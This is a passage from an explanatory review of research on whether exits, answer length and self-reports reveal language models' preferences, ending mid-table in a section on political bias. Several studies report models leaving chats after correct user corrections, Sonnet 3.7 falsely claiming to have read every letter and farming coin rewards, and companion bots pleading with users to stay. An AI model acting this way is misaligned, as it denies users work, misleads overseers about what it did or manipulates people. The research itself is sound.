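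Some exits had little to do with harm. Models left when a user acted as the assistant, when the topic was disgusting, and when a user correctly pointed out a mistake. After one such correction, Qwen wrote that ending the conversation would stop the user from relying on inaccurate information. A model might stop helping a hospital that often corrects its abstracts for the same reason, and this would not be evidence of how the model regards hospitals.

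### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025, updated 2026), Tagliabue and Dung let Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 move between several activities and return to any of them.

They first asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. When asked what they would *most* like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly chose consciousness and understanding. Sonnet 3.7 favoured AI as a topic in one wording, but its answers were spread more evenly in another.

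Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the model's stated interests. Another room had coding problems, a third had repetitive tasks, and the fourth had criticism that belittled the model. After a tour with a preview of every letter, the model could enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway, or wait. It replied to each letter it read. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or 10 for Sonnet 3.7.

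In a third of the sessions, the model could move freely throughout. In another third, the model had 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room once it had read four letters. Entry cost 20 coins for the room with its stated interests, 10 each for coding and repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the remaining sessions, the model earned coins for entering a room from the same point, with 2 for stated interests, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. There were ten sessions for each model and condition, or 90 in all.

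The table shows the average number of letters read per session. These averages are calculated from individual session records because some of the paper's printed averages don't match them. The last column gives the average share of letters from the room with the model's stated interests, where 25% would be an even split.

| Model and condition | Stated interests | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism | Share from stated interests |
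|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Opus 4, costs | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4, rewards | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 55% |
| Sonnet 4, costs | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Sonnet 4, rewards | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7, free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
| Sonnet 3.7, costs | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 27% |
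| Sonnet 3.7, rewards | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 19% |

When they could move freely, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly did what they had said they would like to do. Sonnet 4 went first to the room with its stated interests in every session, and Opus 4 did so in nine out of ten. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference between the rooms. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 diverged when the rooms carried costs or rewards. Opus 4 still read the most letters about its stated interests in both conditions, while Sonnet 4 spread its reading almost evenly under costs and shifted to the criticism under rewards.

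Behaviour in the free sessions matched stated interests, but the alternatives were coding, chores and insults. Many models might prefer a letter about consciousness to any of these. To show that a model follows its own stated interests, the researchers would also have to offer it the letters they wrote for a model with different interests.

Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a 25% share suggests a strong preference when the room costs ten times as much as the cheapest one. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the fee was for entering the room, and a model that had paid once could read all 20 letters. The first four letters in each session came before any fees. The coins also had no other use, and in the eight sessions with a known final balance, Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins. It therefore gave up very little by paying, unlike a mink that has to push open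 a heavy door. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were worth.

The rewards also led to visits without reading. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins per session, mostly by going in and out of the room with the criticism, so the time it spent there would have been a very poor measure of its interest in the letters. In one session, Opus 4 decided to resist collecting coins and stayed in the hallway for most of the remaining time.

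A second experiment tested the models' self-reports with a 42-item well-being questionnaire adapted from one for people, with possible total scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when it was asked to give each answer in a block of code, although the questions were the same. Tagliabue and Dung therefore have more confidence in the comparison between stated interests and behaviour than in the questionnaire alone.

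### Ending conversations that a model ranks low

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, connects exits to a ranking of conversations. It measures *experienced utility*, its term for how good or bad a conversation was for the model, and takes no position on whether the model is conscious.

*Do bots feel bad?*, by the philosopher Williams (2026), describes the method in detail. The researchers gave a model transcripts of two conversations, formatted as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They then fitted a Thurstone model to many of these comparisons. They studied 56 models and also asked for ratings of single conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the ratings and the comparisons was 0.47.

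The researchers also estimated a zero point that separates good conversations from bad ones, which an ordinary utility ranking lacks. On the Center for AI Safety's scale, creative or intellectual work scores +1.32 and coding +0.70, while tedious tasks score −0.33, conversations with a user in crisis −1.34 and attempted jailbreaks −1.63.

In the exit test, the prompt told models that they could call a function to end the conversation, and that it would otherwise continue as normal. Models were more likely to call the function in conversations with lower experienced utility. The Center for AI Safety concludes that models actively try to end bad experiences. Williams thinks this comes closer to testing pleasant and unpleasant states than two other recent lines of research do, but notes that the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others.

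Williams also suggests a simpler explanation. A model might end conversations because it has learned that their topics are inappropriate, and separately report that they made it sad. This would explain the results for jailbreaks and fraud without any common state causing both the reports and the exits. Tedious tasks would make a better test because no rule forbids them. If models also left tedious conversations more often than creative ones, a learned sense of what is inappropriate could hardly explain it.

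A more direct test would change the model while keeping the conversation the same. The researchers had trained probes that predicted utility from a model's activations almost as well as their fitted rankings did. Williams proposes steering a model along the direction such a probe finds, to see whether this alone makes it end a conversation. Without that test, several unrelated features of conversations could explain the exits.

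There is also no matching test for good conversations. Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the behavioural result as models keeping good conversations open, but conversations continued by default, so a model that stayed may have valued the conversation or may simply not have acted. A better test would require an action to continue, such as calling a function for another turn, and would check whether models do this more often in the conversations they rank highly.

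### Claude's option to end a chat

Anthropic added an exit to its chat product in August 2025, which let two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, close a small number of conversations themselves. Anthropic was uncertain whether its models have moral status, and presented the feature as a precaution that took few resources in case they do. *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026) summarises Anthropic's evidence from tests of Opus 4 before its release. In those tests, the model had a strong stated preference against harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could.

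The exit has real consequences, unlike the one Ensign and colleagues offered, because the user can't send another message in that conversation. However, Anthropic lets the user start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. It calls the feature an "ongoing experiment".

Even complete figures on how often Claude uses the feature would be hard to interpret as evidence of its preferences, because Claude has instructions about when to leave. According to Ensign and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 is instructed to leave only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation and an explicit warning. It must never leave when the user may be at risk of suicide or violent harm. So Claude would have to stay in some of the conversations that the Center for AI Safety found models rank lowest, even if it preferred to leave.

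Instructions can also cause exits. Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations in 2023, and a leaked version of its instructions required it to do so in a confrontation with the user. An automatic classifier ended other conversations. Users complained that Bing left too often. Its exits resulted mostly from rules meant to avoid controversial output.

An exit may also affect a model that never uses it. Mehta compared the same model with and without an exit tool in eight kinds of conversation, from ordinary frustration to verbal abuse, to see whether the tool changes how the model speaks. If a model writes less when it has an exit, its answers in an experiment that measures both length and leaving will be shorter for reasons unrelated to the topic.

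### Other reasons to stay or leave

Offering a model any tool can suggest a way out of answering. As a control, Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only returned a random word, and the model used it to avoid answering uncomfortable requests. A call to an exit tool may therefore mean only that the tool was the most readily available alternative to answering.

Results can also be misleading when a tool doesn't do what the model expects. Because the exit tool in the study didn't end anything, Qwen sometimes called it repeatedly. In one case it called the tool 13 times, concluded that its attempts had been unsuccessful, and wrote the story the user had asked for. Qwen probably didn't understand that the tool would have no effect, so the repeated calls don't necessarily show a desperate wish to leave, and the finished story doesn't necessarily show a willingness to help.

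Sonnet 3.7 had the opposite problem in the four rooms. In more than 95% of test runs, it stopped exploring after five to seven minutes, with many letters still unread, and claimed to have answered every one. The software kept only the last 100 actions in its history, so information about the remaining letters may have been lost. When Tagliabue and Dung told it how many of a room's 20 letters it had read, it finished the room before moving on. When they told it there were 80 letters in total, it treated this as an instruction to read them all. How long it continued therefore depended heavily on the information it had about what was left to do.

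A model may also finish early because it expects to run out of room in its context window. In a long session revising the hospital's abstract, this would look like a loss of interest. One check is to start the same revision in two conversations, one nearly full and one nearly empty. If the model wraps up early only in the nearly full one, the context limit is a better explanation than a loss of interest.

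Some developers directly train models to decide when to stop. CaRT, a method described by Carnegie Mellon University, teaches a model to judge whether it has enough information or should continue a dialogue. Its developers tested it in simulated medical conversations. A model trained this way should end a conversation once another question is unlikely to help, whether or not it favours the subject.

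Other models continue when they have little reason to. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents with search tools rarely stop searching in response to results they have judged useless. Its analysis separates the effect of each further useless result from that of an earlier useful one, since an agent may stop because it can already answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with an obstacle that wouldn't go away and a limit of 80 steps. About a third of baseline runs ended only because they reached the limit, and a different set-up cut this to 7%. Persistence that changes this much with the set-up is poor evidence that an agent cares about the task.

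Commercial training can also push models towards staying, because a company that earns more when users keep talking has a reason to reward answers that prolong the conversation. Some companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, respond to a goodbye with a plea to stay. The model may then appear very willing to continue, but so would any model with the same training or instructions. As with length bias, this effect would distort a comparison between topics only if it were stronger for some topics, such as personal ones.

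### Leaving compared with length

An exit supplies the alternative that an ordinary long answer lacks, but someone has to describe it, and the description affects the result. A simple formula shows when this matters:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w + d

P is the chance that the model leaves, w is the effect of how the offer to leave is worded, and d is the model's tendency to leave that kind of conversation. Suppose a model leaves 2% of conversations about the hospital and 4% of those about the shelter under one wording, and a second wording raises the hospital figure to 20%. If the second wording changes w by the same amount for both, the shelter figure should rise to about 34%. Both rates are much higher under the second wording, but the odds of leaving a conversation about the shelter are still about twice the odds of leaving one about the hospital.

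This assumption is plausible within one method, since Ensign and colleagues found that rewording mostly changed how often models left and had little effect on which kinds of conversation they left. It seems to fail across methods, because models left different prompts depending on whether they had the tool, the code word or the check. A difference between the hospital and the shelter would therefore be much more persuasive if it appeared with all three methods.

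Exits are also rare in ordinary work, so they provide less data than length, which can be measured for every answer. A study needs about 2,300 conversations of each kind to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between exit rates of 1% and 2%. A more tempting offer would produce more exits, but also more exits that reflect only the offer.

A fair test with the grants would ask the model for one revision after another and let it switch at any point to a named alternative, such as editing a library's opening hours. The switch would have to be real, and the requests would have to be equally polite, difficult and numerous for both causes. If the model still left the shelter's abstract sooner with every form of the offer, that would be better evidence of a preference than the 190 extra words in the hospital's. But it would only show a preference between two pieces of work. The model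 might care equally about both causes and leave the shelter's abstract sooner because it is duller to revise.

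## How length and effort compare with what models say they value

A researcher who suspects that a model would rather write for the hospital than for the shelter can also ask the model which it prefers. If its answer matched the lengths of its abstracts, each would somewhat support the other. In March 2026, Nahum and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale with GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All five models were at least a year old by then. None writes hidden reasoning, which now makes up much of the output of leading models, so the results may not carry over to newer systems.

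### Reported motivation and the length of answers

The study used 1,305 tasks in 15 categories, from solving equations to planning a holiday. In one conversation, a model rated how motivated it was to do a task, from 1 to 100. In a separate conversation it did the task, and GPT-4o graded the answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including effort and completion. The model then rated how motivated it had been, and how motivated it would be to do something similar. The table shows how these ratings correlated with what each model did, averaged across the five models.

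| When the model rated its motivation | Tokens | Judged effort | Judged completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Before the task, after rating interest, fear and so on | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| After the task | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| After the task, for a similar one | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

When the researchers asked for the same ratings twice, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.88, so unreliable ratings can't explain the weak correlations with length.

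Ratings given after the task produce the highest figures, but they are the least useful as a check. The answer was already part of the conversation, so a model could infer from its length and detail that it must have been motivated. Only the ratings given before the task are forecasts, and their correlation of 0.18 with length means they account for about 3% of its variation.

Effort scores look like better evidence than length, but GPT-4o, which assigned them, barely separated trying hard from doing well. Across all answers, its effort scores correlated at 0.83 with its completion scores and 0.81 with its quality scores. The motivation ratings also partly reflect ability, since they correlated at 0.78 with the models' reported confidence that they could do the task and −0.74 with their reported fear of doing it badly. So a model may report low motivation for a task it can't do, then do it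 badly and get a low effort score.

Some of the tasks made a correlation between motivation and length almost certain. Up to 239 of them, or 18%, were requests that a model should refuse or physical jobs that it can't perform. When models explained their lowest ratings, they typically used words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "physical". A model that rates an illegal request 5 and then declines in two sentences adds to the correlation, but this is no evidence that it writes more for a harmless cause it likes.

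### Whether the kind of task explains the correlation

Since task category explained 68% of the variation in ratings, the 0.18 could come entirely from differences between categories. A formula shows what else we would need to know:

correlation = B × √(0.68 × s) + W × √(0.32 × (1 − s))

B is the correlation between the categories' average ratings and their average lengths, W is the correlation among tasks within a category, and s is the share of the variation in length that category explains. (This puts each task in a single category, although some of the real tasks belonged to several.)

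If s is 20%, the correlation is about 0.37 × B + 0.51 × W. If W is zero, a B of 0.49 produces the observed 0.18, and the ratings would not predict length among tasks of the same kind. If B is zero, W must be 0.36, which would be a more interesting result than the overall 0.18. The published figures fit both possibilities. Nahum and colleagues don't report correlations within categories, but they released their data, so anyone can calculate them.

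Even a clearly positive W would be hard to interpret, because tasks in the same category can require very different amounts of text. One task called for 20 tips on making a good first impression in an interview, and another called for 15 ways to demonstrate skills in an interview. If a model reported more motivation for the 20 tips and wrote more for that task, the extra length would only show that it had followed the instructions.

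### Choices, rewards and threats

The ratings predicted choices more convincingly than they predicted length. Nahum and colleagues gave each model 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told it to pick one and do it. They stopped the model once it had picked, without warning it beforehand. On average, the chosen task was rated 12 points higher than the other. A 10-point gap in ratings multiplied the odds of choosing the higher-rated task by about 1.2 for Llama and 3.6 for GPT-4o Mini. When a model switched its choice between two runs of the same pair, the ratings of the two tasks didn't differ significantly.

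The researchers also tried to change the model's motivation by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a promise of reward or a threat of punishment. This is a better test of length than the correlations, because the task stays the same. The table shows averages across all five models. It gives choice figures for only three of the added sentences, because the others could not apply to one task in a pair without affecting the other task.

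| Framing | Motivation before the task | Judged effort | Tokens | Chose the framed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 5.56 | 541 | 50% |
| Loss of money | 91 | 5.43 | 569 | – |
| Punishment | 87 | 4.96 | 411 | 62% |
| Purpose | 85 | 5.54 | 549 | – |
| Competition | 84 | 5.58 | 534 | – |
| Encouragement | 84 | 5.58 | 521 | – |
| Reward of $1,000 | 82 | 5.42 | 523 | 81% |
| Guilt | 82 | 5.54 | 524 | – |
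| Legacy | 79 | 5.20 | 412 | – |
| Futility | 68 | 5.38 | 465 | 13% |
| Meaninglessness | 56 | 5.08 | 381 | – |

All eight framings meant to motivate the models raised their reported motivation, but only two made the answers longer, and none clearly raised judged effort. The threat of punishment increased reported motivation by 12 points but shortened the average answer by 24%. The discouraging framings lowered reported motivation, judged effort and answer length.

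A reward of $1,000 lengthened Gemini's answers by 9% but shortened GPT-4o's by 10%. Nahum and colleagues say the warning about losing money consistently increased length, but in their detailed results, Llama's answers fell from 527 tokens to 484.

The reward is the most informative case because it made models report more motivation and choose the task far more often, while their answers became slightly shorter on average. If reported motivation and choice both reflect a preference, answer length did not reflect it. But the reports and choices could be a direct response to the word "reward", since models are trained on many texts in which people say they want money and then choose the option that pays.

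Other results suggest that the ratings partly reproduce what people would say. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated either a typical person or an AI system would be to do each of 60 tasks. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with the guesses about people and 0.39 with the guesses about AI. Participants expected a person, but not an AI system, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, and the models' ratings for this task were high. A language model can't volunteer at a shelter, so its rating more plausibly reflects how people write about volunteering than anything the model would do.

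### The order of arguments in a long answer

In a long answer, a model might also put the points it values most first. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the order of points in long answers with the choices models make in short ones. They tested small models from five families, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

For the short answers, a model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should tell the public about an illness. Each action came with a set of values that the model didn't see, such as honesty and courage for one action and privacy for the other. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and used TrueSkill, a rating system for team games, to score each of the 301 values.

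For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, and GPT-4o labelled the values in every argument. The position of a value in an answer was

position = number of the first argument that contains the value / total number of arguments

If a value first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and the sixth of ten in another, its average position is 0.4. A lower average is meant to indicate that the model has a stronger preference for the value.

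The rankings from short and long answers were weakly correlated. Changing the number of arguments also changed the ranking, and the ranking from answers with 5 arguments agreed less with those from the other two lengths than those two did with each other. Assistant training modestly improved the agreement between short and long answers.

This disagreement is between two stated preferences rather than between a statement and incidental behaviour. The models were instructed to arrange the arguments by their own values and to begin with the side they agreed with, so the order also stated a preference, in a longer format. In an ordinary grant abstract, order would be even harder to interpret, because applicants by custom describe the need before the budget, whichever matters more to them.

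Nair and Wang also measured how specific each argument was by counting the levels of supporting detail beneath its main point. For most of the trained models, values that ranked higher in the short answers tended to get less specific arguments. One Qwen model, for example, ranked avoiding conflict below respect and trust, and its arguments for avoiding conflict were sometimes more detailed because it added a counterargument based on respect and trust. Nair and Wang suggest that arguing for less preferred values may also take more persuasion. Elaboration depth could mislead us about the grants in the same way if a model added detail to the shelter's abstract because it expected donors to need more convincing.

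### Whether surveys agree with one another

Comparing response length with a survey is useful only if the survey measures something stable. The main evidence that surveys can do this comes from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, whose 2025 ranking method Zhou and Ackerman later used. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports that Mazeika's team found models' preferences to be coherent, and more so in larger models.

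A coherent ranking could still have no connection to anything the model does outside the survey. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings, for example, were very consistent but made almost no difference to the models' writing.

Other surveys have produced less coherent results. Hung reports that Mikaelson and colleagues gave models trade-offs written for AI systems and found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations they tested. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the setting a model worked in altered the rates at which it traded one outcome for another by a median factor of 2.47. These studies used different models, outcomes and questions, so it is hard to tell why they disagree.

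In August 2026, Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the question. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations. Eight models faced each outcome five times in each of five formats. In one format the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted which it would choose. In two more, Hung offered the model points along with an unwelcome outcome that grew more intense, described either in numbers or in words, and recorded when the model stopped taking the points. In the last, Hung asked the model directly for an exchange rate between two outcomes.

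Hung then split the variation in scores into parts. The part that distinguishes one model's ranking from another's and stays the same across formats had a variance of 0.028. The part that distinguishes the models but changes with the format had a variance of 0.196. The share that depends on the format is therefore

0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028) = 0.876

or 87.6%. In simulated data where the format made no difference, the same calculation gave 28% on average.

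Similar formats agreed closely. Choosing an outcome correlated at 0.99 with predicting that choice, and the two points formats correlated at 0.86 with each other. But choices correlated at only 0.01 with the points format in numbers, and at −0.29 with the one in words. Hung acknowledges that an error in the direction of the scale could explain the negative figure.

The 87.6% describes differences *between* models, so it doesn't mean that a single model's answers are almost all noise. The five models in the main analysis had fairly similar preferences, which left little to distinguish them. Preferences that all the models share do count when we ask whether one model prefers the hospital to the shelter. If we include them, Hung's variances imply that about 30% of the systematic variation in a model's scores would remain after a change of format, which still makes those scores a poor standard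 for judging length.

Hung rates how well a model's ranking would generalise to new formats on a scale from 0 to 1, and the five formats together reached 0.35. Doubling the repetitions would raise this only to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

Hung's study came out of a research sprint and has some large gaps. Claude Opus 4.8, Llama and Hermes gave too many unusable answers for the main analysis, and Claude refused 18% of the questions. Hung also designed a format in which the model would act on its preference but didn't run it, so the study only compares survey answers with other survey answers.

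### Principles and choices in context

Another way to check a survey is to see whether a model applies the principles it endorses to particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions with ten paraphrases each, and matched them with concrete scenarios. They call the choices in these scenarios revealed preferences, although the model never carried them out. For each question they calculated

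deviation = |share of scenario choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

A model that endorses a principle in nine out of ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one pedestrian to avoid hitting five. When swerving would kill two people, it chose to let the car hit the five.

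That example looks like a departure from the stated principle, but others are less clear. One general question asked whether *people* care more about looks than money in a partner. In the matching scenario, the model played a man, Peter, or a woman, Kate, and chose a date. A model can believe that most people care more about looks and still have Kate pick the richer man, so a deviation here isn't a contradiction between two preferences.

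Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 84% of the general questions neutrally, and Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues examined the effect of allowing such answers. They tested 24 models on 16 values, first by asking which of two values matters more, then with 3,000 dilemmas, also hypothetical, in which the values conflict. In one version the model had to choose one of the two, while in another it could also answer that they were equal or that it depends.

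When models had to pick a side in both parts, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely. Letting them give neutral answers to the abstract questions usually improved it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This is probably because the models no longer had to choose arbitrarily between values they ranked about equally, and Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before building the ranking. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time. This left too few decisive choices for a good ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

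So the same models can appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers a researcher allows. The correlation between capability and agreement also depended on the format. Among the 16 models with a capability score, it was 0.58 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, and slightly negative in the other two versions.

Comparing the lengths of abstracts is like a forced choice, because the model has no way to abstain. A model that is indifferent between the two causes will still write a longer abstract for one of them. Researchers can partly correct for this by deciding in advance how small a difference to count as a tie.

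### When self-reports predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked whether earlier studies had used the wrong questions. Many had given models a Big Five personality test, which measures broad traits such as agreeableness. Even in people, these traits predict specific actions only weakly. Their alternative was a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which asks about one specific action, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

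The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks, varying the temperature, the system prompt and other conditions to get about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. When the self-report and the behaviour came from the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for going along with others' opinions, and 0.22 for risk-taking in the card game. The most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 or 0.07 on these tasks. On a test of implicit bias, the correlation for the specific questions was −0.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more of them.

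Some of this agreement came from having the questions and the task in the same conversation, where the model could reread its stated intention when it acted. It wasn't instructed to be consistent in either part of the experiment. When the two parts took place in separate conversations, the relationship between self-reports and behaviour held for implicit bias and honesty but broke down for going along with others. Giving the model a detailed persona made its self-reports more stable across conversations, but didn't bring its behaviour into line with them.

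Nahum and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since motivation ratings given in a separate conversation predicted length less well than ratings given after the answer. To test the model fairly with the grants, researchers would therefore ask it about the abstracts in a separate conversation. They would also ask something specific, such as how much detail it intends to include for the hospital, rather than whether it values children's health. But even if the model accurately forecast its own word count, that would show only that it can predict its habits.

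### From elicited preferences to games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts compared 15 tests of preference, ten established and five of their own design, with behaviour in three games. They used three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They cite Gu and colleagues, Mahajan and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Shen and colleagues as part of the evidence that models' choices vary with how researchers present the options.

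The tests consisted of choices, such as how to divide money with another person or how much to give up for the environment. In the games, the model played up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose strategy it knew. It could contribute to a shared fund, pay to prevent a collective loss, or draw on a shared resource that might run out. From each set of choices, Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight the model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, habit and random mistakes, so that they wouldn't mistake poor play for selfishness.

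A simplified version of the shared fund shows why the weights matter. Suppose that contributing a token costs the model 0.4 tokens overall and earns its partner 0.8. If *a* is the share of the model's concern for earnings that goes to its partner, the value of contributing is

(1 − a) × (−0.4) + a × 0.8

A model with *a* = 0.5 gains 0.2 and should contribute. A model with *a* = 0 loses 0.4 and should keep the token.

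In the tests, all three models gave themselves and the other person about equal weight, so *a* was close to 0.5, but in every game it was close to zero. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than the tests predicted.

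Choices in one game predicted choices in another much better. Abels and colleagues had models play characters whose instructions described what they cared about, then used the estimates from one game to predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that the model pursued its instructed priorities perfectly. Behaviour still depended on the game. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, a perfect match would have been an estimated weight of 1 on it. The estimates averaged 0.95 in the tests, 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, and 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

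The models may be more generous in the tests than in the games because they have learned that people who divide money in an experiment are expected to share, and that people try to win games. In that case, both sets of choices follow conventions, and neither is better evidence of what the models value. The results therefore don't show that the models pretend to be generous in the tests and reveal their real preferences in the games. The study also used a single description of each game, so different wording might have changed the results.

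### What a disagreement can show

When length and a survey disagree, it is tempting to treat the survey as the standard and conclude that length is a bad measure. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose that a survey has a correlation of *a* with what a model really values, that length has a correlation of *b* with it, and that nothing else affects both. The correlation between the survey and length should then be

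a × b

The correlation of 0.18 that Nahum and colleagues found could equally come from an excellent survey and a poor length-based measure (0.9 × 0.2) or from a poor survey and a fairly good length-based measure (0.3 × 0.6). The two measures can't both be good, because if each correlated at 0.9 with the same value, they would correlate at 0.81 with each other.

A disagreement between a model's survey answers and its behaviour also doesn't show that the model was lying or that it has no preference. Showing that it lied would require evidence that it believed something other than what it reported. The survey and the behaviour might reflect different dispositions, such as how the model talks about animal charities and how it works for them.

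Agreement between the two measures can also mislead, because a third factor that affects both will make them agree more than *a* × *b* implies. Refusals are one such factor in Nahum and colleagues' data, since a forbidden task gets both a low rating and a short answer. A correlation of 0.18 could therefore appear even if neither measure reflected the model's values.

Adding a third measure makes it possible to estimate *b* itself. If a researcher also records which task the model chooses, then

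b² = r(length, survey) × r(length, choice) / r(survey, choice)

where each r is the correlation between two of the measures. With invented correlations of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.60, b² is 0.045 and *b* is about 0.21, while the same method puts the survey at about 0.85. Length would then be the weak measure.

This works only if the three measures have nothing in common except the value, and that condition can easily fail. In Hung's results, a survey in which the model makes a choice and another in which it predicts the choice have a correlation of 0.99, so the formula would make both look nearly perfect, whatever they measured. For the grants, a better set of measures would be the answer to a specific question in one conversation, a real choice between the abstracts in another, and the lengths of abstracts that differ only in who benefits.

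For some purposes, it doesn't matter which measure is closest to the model's values. A shelter that uses a model to write its applications needs to know whether they are worse than the hospital's. It has to compare the applications to find out, because a model that says it cares equally about both causes could still write the shelter a worse one.

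## Unequal length and quality in deployed systems

To compare its applications with the hospital's, the shelter would need two requests that are identical except for the cause. Auditors test publicly deployed models in the same way. They change the subject of a request, or who seems to be making it, and check whether the answer gets worse. They usually want to know whether users get equal service, so they look at refusals, missing information and security flaws as well as length. But worse answers for one group can look like evidence that the model is against that group.

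### Opposing political requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair concern the same topic, such as healthcare policy, but come from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score poorly if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points. Anthropic did not rely on length alone, because answers of the same length can use more or less persuasive language.

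Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All of these models are now more than a year old. The scores also don't measure which side gets the better answers. If Llama 4's unequal pairs split evenly between the two sides, the model would have no overall political lean, but many users would still get worse answers than their opponents.

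Some of the inequality could come from differences in how much evidence exists. Some requests are for the research that supports a position, and an honest answer will be longer when there is more research to describe. System prompts could also matter. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and Claude's prompt included instructions on political balance.

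The scores depended somewhat on the grader. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, but the overall scores they gave differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

A high score doesn't show that a model has no political preferences. Anthropic trains Claude to discuss politics without revealing a side, and a model with a strong preference could learn to do that.

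OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, which covers 100 topics with five questions each. The questions on each topic range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores each answer on its own, from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. One criterion is asymmetric coverage, which means emphasising one view when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

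Because the grader never compares two answers, this test could miss a difference in depth between the answers liberals and conservatives get. The questions also differ in more than slant. On family life, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, while the strongly conservative one is about why so many young women see children as a curse.

Strongly liberal questions produced the most bias. OpenAI's criteria for bias include amplifying the user's stance, so part of this bias could come from a tendency to agree with whoever is asking. A model that agreed with everyone would give slanted answers to both sides without preferring either.

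### Shorter answers to sensitive questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) measured response length directly. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models developed in China and five from the United States, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3%.

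Refusals are short, so they could explain a low average length by themselves. Pan and Xu therefore also counted characters without the refusals. They did a separate count for 30 less sensitive questions, many about leaders and laws that people in China can discuss publicly. The table shows the average for any model they ran at several temperatures.

| Model | All 145 questions | 30 less sensitive questions | Ratio |
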